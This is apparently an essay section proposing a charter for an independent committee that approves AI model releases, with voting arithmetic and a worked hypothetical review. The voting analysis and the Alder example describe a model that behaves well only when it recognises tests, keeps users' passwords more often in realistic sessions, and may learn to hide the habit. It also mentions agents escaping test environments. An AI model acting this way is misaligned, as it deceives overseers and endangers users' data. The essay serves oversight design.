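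Choosing D and H means judging whose losses count and how much, and technical skill gives reviewers no special authority to do that. Elected governments have the best claim to set these values because they answer to the people who would bear both kinds of loss. Reviewers would then estimate p and explain their estimate. If governments don't act, the people running the check will have to choose D and H themselves, and they should publish their values before testing begins so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

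## A charter for the final check

Reviewers who publish their values before testing begins need a charter that states them. The charter must cover more than a trial committee's does, because these reviewers can refuse approval. Two published proposals give reviewers that power in different ways.

### A supervisor and a board

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a team of supervisors inside each AI developer, with the same access as an employee. All the developers would pay for the teams through a common fund, so none would directly pay its own supervisors. The team could stop a developer from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents act outside a sealed test environment. The person who holds that power would not report to the chief executive. The team would take a concern first to a named senior manager,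 then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a different situation, in which the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the project's main steps. The project's engineers would present a safety case before and after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each time.

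| | Supervisor | Project board |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Competing companies | One government project |
| Legal basis | A contract at first, later a law | An act of Congress |
| If nobody acts | The developer goes ahead | The project waits |
| Who can start an emergency stop | The supervisor | Any technical employee, or the president |
| Who can prolong it | An independent body | Increasingly senior staff, then the board |

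Rosenbacke and colleagues call their design a start, and for now they ask developers only to publish who holds which powers. They warn that a contract binds only those who sign it, and is weakest when stopping would mean losing years of work. The supervisor would also depend on the developer for access and expertise. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

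Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea. She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for much more capable models, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. She also concedes that fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts, and that an employee could use the emergency stop for sabotage.

The board's default suits a final release check better, but a board that meets only occasionally would miss what a supervisor sees every day. The charter below therefore combines an analyst who works at the developer with a committee that must approve each release.

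A body with binding powers over a technology company already exists. Meta set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and it must follow the board's orders to restore or remove posts. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report more than 200 decisions. By the board's own count, Meta has also adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations at least in part. But restoring a post has little effect on Meta's business, so this record is weak evidence that a developer would accept a decision not to approve its best model.

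### Members and money

No law yet creates a release committee, so this charter is a contract between developers and an independent foundation. The numbers in it are judgment calls, and other drafters could reasonably choose different ones.

1. A developer needs the committee's approval before it releases a model above an agreed level of capability, publishes such a model's weights, or substantially changes an approved model's safeguards, tools or permitted users. It needs approval after a shorter review before its own staff use the model for real work. The chief executive signs each application and states that the model is safe enough.
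2. The committee has five members: two specialists in testing AI, a statistician, a safety expert from another industry, and a lawyer or ethicist. A national academy of sciences proposes candidates and the foundation appoints them. Developers can object only to a conflict of interest.
3. Members serve a single five-year term, and one seat changes each year. Only the other members can remove a colleague, and only for misconduct or incapacity. Members accept no money from any developer during their term or for two years afterwards.
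4. Developers pay into a common fund three years ahead and cannot withdraw the money. No contributor supplies more than 20%.
5. The fund covers members' legal costs and damages unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Members choose their own lawyers.

The first clause covers changes to a model because something approved for one use can end up being used for another, as when doctors gave encainide to patients with few symptoms. It also covers internal use because the FDA can stop a sponsor before the first volunteer takes a drug.

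Trial sponsors usually choose their own committees, and public funding only partly changes this. In *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care*, the plan for a British trial in newborn babies, the investigators nominate the members and the public funder approves them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a precedent for the academy's list in the US board that oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. For that board, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people, the president nominates up to five members, and the Senate confirms them.

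The two-year ban on payments is a response to the VIGOR chair's contract with Merck. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggested the 20% cap for a separate body that would judge developers' public answers about who can stop them. The cap requires at least five contributors, so if only three developers signed, charities or governments would have to supply at least 40% of the money.

Legal protection is rare in practice. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, examined 13 charters and found only one that mentioned it. Their sample may not be typical, because charters are hard to obtain. They asked for the charters of 18 published COVID-19 trials and received four. Three of the others in the sample came from court cases.

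### Evidence and thresholds

6. The developer gives the committee every test result, including failures and results from abandoned versions, along with its incident reports and evidence of the model's benefits. It also provides the model with and without safeguards. The committee publishes the fact of every refusal of access.
7. The foundation employs an analyst, with a small staff, who works at the developer, repeats the most important tests and reports only to the committee. For each review, two members also commission one test each from outside teams that they choose.
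8. Before testing begins, the committee publishes its thresholds and what each is meant to prevent. It can refuse a model that passes them all if it finds another serious danger. It can approve a model that fails one only if all five members agree. It gives written reasons in both cases.

A committee that sees only part of the evidence can misread it, as PROPATRIA's did. Ten of the charters that Eckstein and colleagues read gave members the results for each trial arm. One, from a commercial breast cancer trial, limited members to blinded data and gave them no way to ask for more. The charter for the final check includes evidence of benefit because the FDA advises trial committees to judge a treatment's safety alongside how well it works.

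The case for a separate analyst is stronger than trial practice suggests. Seven charters assigned the statistical reports to an independent or project statistician, but another left them to the lead investigators. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare ways for a developer to check its own controls. Employees know the company and can examine secret material safely, but outsiders may not trust them. An outside firm looks more independent, but it sees less unless sensitive data leaves the company. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. The charter keeps the analyst on the premises for the same security reasons, but the foundation pays the salary.

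According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new attacks, whereas findings about who may approve a release last longer. The analyst can therefore check the developer's security and decision-making during the year and use the review period to test the model. Analysts may be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely.

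The charter should explain why each threshold exists. Nobody can foresee every result, and a member who knows the reason for a limit can recognise a danger that falls just outside its wording. Ten of the trial charters gave stopping boundaries as numbers without further guidance, and only two explained that the boundaries reflected the evidence needed to change medical practice.

### The decision

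9. The developer presents its case in an open session and leaves. Each member writes down a provisional vote, with reasons, before the closed discussion. If all five favour release, one member, drawn by lot, argues against it.
10. A hosted release needs four votes, however many members attend. Publishing the weights needs five.
11. The committee decides within 20 working days of receiving a complete application and can extend this once by ten days. It can approve the release, limit it, ask for more tests or safeguards, or refuse it. If it makes no decision, the developer cannot release the model.

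The developer leaves before the release committee's private sessions, because a Merck employee stayed in the monitoring committee's private sessions during the VIGOR trial. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the plan for a trial of stopping antibiotics, lets the people in charge of the trial learn only whether its committee recommends continuing. The release committee tells the developer more than that, so that the developer can fix the model, but keeps the prompts for later tests secret.

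Twenty days is twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. The deadline spares the developer an open-ended review, and if the committee runs out of time, the default protects the public. The rule about absent members also settles ties. Four of the 13 trial charters contained nothing on how members should reach a decision.

### How many votes should a release need?

Suppose each of the five members wrongly refuses a safe model 5% of the time and misses an unsafe one 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one member can refuse, the probability that all five approve a safe model is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the committee refuses 23% of safe models. It releases an unsafe model only if all five miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

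Under a majority rule, three members have to make the same mistake. That cuts false refusals to 0.1% but raises wrongful releases to 16%. Requiring four votes for release falls between the two:

| Votes needed for release | Safe models refused | Unsafe models released | Unsafe models released if one in five misleads everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 16% | 21% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 20% |
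| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.2% | 20% |

Whether to require four votes or five depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models submitted are unsafe. Requiring the fifth vote blocks about three more unsafe models and about 183 more safe ones. The fifth vote is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than about 65 times as bad as a needless refusal. Publishing dangerous weights could easily be that bad, but a limited release on the developer's own computers often would not be.

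The last column shows that these figures are too optimistic, because the members all read the same analyst's report about the same model. If the model recognises the tests and behaves well, all five see the same reassuring results. Suppose this happens with one unsafe model in five, and each member independently misses 12.5% of the other unsafe models. Each member still misses 30% overall, but no voting rule can keep wrongful releases below 20% of unsafe models. The fifth vote would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful release were more than about 2,100 times as bad as a needless refusal.

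Adding members would not help, because they would read the same report. The two separately commissioned tests might help if the outside teams use different methods. Written provisional votes address another source of shared error, which is that members tend to follow whoever speaks first. The rule about unanimous votes has a precedent in the Babylonian Talmud, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. If every judge voted to convict, the accused went free, because unanimity was taken to mean that the court had stopped looking for a defence.

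### After the vote

12. Nobody at the developer can override a refusal. If a government lawfully orders a release, the committee publishes its refusal within a day, with the responsible official's name and stated reasons.
13. The developer can appeal within ten working days to three people who have never served on the committee. They can send a decision back if the committee broke the charter or overlooked evidence. The model stays unreleased meanwhile.
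14. A newly approved hosted model goes first to a limited group of users. The developer reports serious incidents within 24 hours. Any member, or the analyst, can order a 72-hour pause, and three members can extend it or withdraw the approval. The developer rehearses a withdrawal twice a year.
15. Every two years, outside reviewers examine a sample of approvals and refusals and publish their findings. The developer stores refused models securely so that the analyst can test them again with better methods.

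Trial charters tend to leave the final decision to the people who run the trial. In *Study Protocol for Better Evidence for Selecting Transplant Fluids (BEST-Fluids)*, the plan for a kidney transplant trial, the investigators alone decide whether to stop. Only two of the charters Eckstein and colleagues read covered a dispute between the committee and those in charge. One provided an outside arbitrator, and the other let the committee disband but barred its members from announcing what they had recommended. After AstraZeneca's announcement, the public learned of the committee's objection only because a government agency published it, so the release charter makes publication automatic.

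Limited release is modeled on the FDA's suggestion that short trials pause before each dose increase so that a committee has time to review the results. Two votes are enough to block a first release, but withdrawing approval takes three, because people may by then depend on the model, as patients do on a treatment already in use.

The biennial review must cover approvals as well as refusals, since failing to stop a model can be the more serious mistake. Reviewers should judge the members' reasoning, not the outcome. Retesting refused models would also provide evidence of how often refusals were unnecessary, which medicine usually lacks.

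### One release under the charter

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to Alder, a hypothetical model that writes and runs software. One published threshold concerns dangerous pathogens. The committee accepts at most a 5% chance, across all versions, of approving a model that gives harmful help with at least one in 1,000 requests about them. The analyst sends the first version about 4,100 new prompts, and it gives no harmful answers. It also passes the other agreed tests.

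While reading the records of routine programming tasks, the analyst notices that in six of 2,000 sessions, Alder kept a copy of an invented customer's password after finishing the job. No threshold covers this behavior. The developer's previous model never did this in 2,000 sessions on the same tasks. If both models were equally likely to do it, the chance that all six cases would come from Alder would be 1 in 64.

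Three members vote to release Alder, pointing out that it never used the passwords. Two vote against, because nobody can explain why it kept them. A majority rule would have allowed the release, but under the charter the committee asks for more tests. The developer appeals, arguing that nobody had mentioned passwords. It loses because the charter lets the committee act on an unlisted danger if it gives reasons.

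The analyst then runs 10,000 more sessions, 5,000 with obvious signs of a test and 5,000 made to look like real work. Alder keeps passwords in ten of the obvious tests and 45 of the realistic sessions. Since it does this more often when a session looks less like a test, the original result probably understated the problem.

The developer traces the habit to a training exercise that rewarded Alder for quickly resuming interrupted jobs, removes the exercise, and retrains the model. The new version starts the check again and needs about 4,900 clean answers on pathogens, because a second attempt gets a smaller share of the permitted error. It also completes 5,000 realistic programming sessions without keeping a password, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%.

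Four members now approve a release to 10,000 customers. The fifth objects that retraining may have taught Alder to hide passwords better, and the committee publishes the objection with its decision. With the customers' consent, the developer searches their systems for stored passwords. After two months without an incident, the committee allows a general release.

The whole review takes 11 weeks instead of four. Nobody will know whether the first version would have harmed anyone, so customers may have waited the extra seven weeks for nothing. But when the committee asked for more tests, it had evidence of an unexplained habit and an easy way to investigate it.

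### Objections

The committee could become a formality that makes every release look safe. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a veto over military uses of AI research, calls this kind of process laundering. People record their concerns, feel that they have done their duty and carry on. This can happen even when a body has real power. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The foundation could test the committee by occasionally having an outside team submit a model with a planted fault, without telling the members or the analyst. If the committee often missed such faults, the public would know that its approval meant little.

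Capture is harder to prevent. Common funding removes the most obvious pressure, but the members will come from a small field where many people have worked for a developer or hope to. Trial committees have a similar problem. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 members, many of whom described recruitment as somewhat exclusive and only one of whom had received specific training. The foundation should advertise seats and train newcomers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that such rules reduce dependence and make it more visible without ending it.

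A government or a political movement could also capture the committee. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine her board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from gaining other powers. Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to harm to hold votes equal to the experts'. Those communities have a strong claim to help decide which harms matter most, but five seats cannot represent everyone a widely used model affects. They would have more influence through public consultation on the thresholds than through a single vote on test results.

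Critics who say a final check comes too late are partly right. This charter covers internal use, so the committee would see a model before staff relied on it. It doesn't cover training, when agents can already escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did. Both published designs apply from the start of a large training run, and a developer would need a supervisor with authority from that point as well as the committee.

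Executives might use the committee's approval to escape blame. At present, the public can sometimes tell who is responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's go/no-go procedure at 75%, largely because the procedure says that the executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. The chief executive must still sign, and so remains responsible, and the contract should state that approval is no defence if the developer concealed or ignored a danger. But punishing every bad outcome would make people too cautious, just as some surgeons protect their records by turning away the sickest patients.

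A voluntary charter binds only developers careful enough to sign it. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model in which each organisation chooses a level of restraint between 0 and 1. Restraint improves its reputation but costs it money and lets rivals take business. With the paper's example numbers, every organisation settles at 0.15. If the others show more restraint, an organisation gains by showing less, because there is more business to take. The model is less useful as support for a veto, because it assumes that a veto makes everyone comply.

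Rosenbacke and colleagues would have binding stops take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could also refuse to deal with companies that stayed out. An unwilling developer might still find other backers, so the check eventually needs a law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could in time use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk releases, and require more tests or safeguards when the evidence falls short. Domestic authorisation would still not stop a developer abroad from publishing a similar model's weights.

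The committee will also block some useful systems. If its members were as accurate as the voting example assumes, it would wrongly refuse about one safe model in 44. Each release would also arrive about four weeks later, although the developer could train its next model in the meantime, so releases need not become less frequent. The committee can reduce the loss by refusing general access to a model but approving it for some users, such as vetted medical researchers. It should also publish an estimate of the benefits lost through each refusal.
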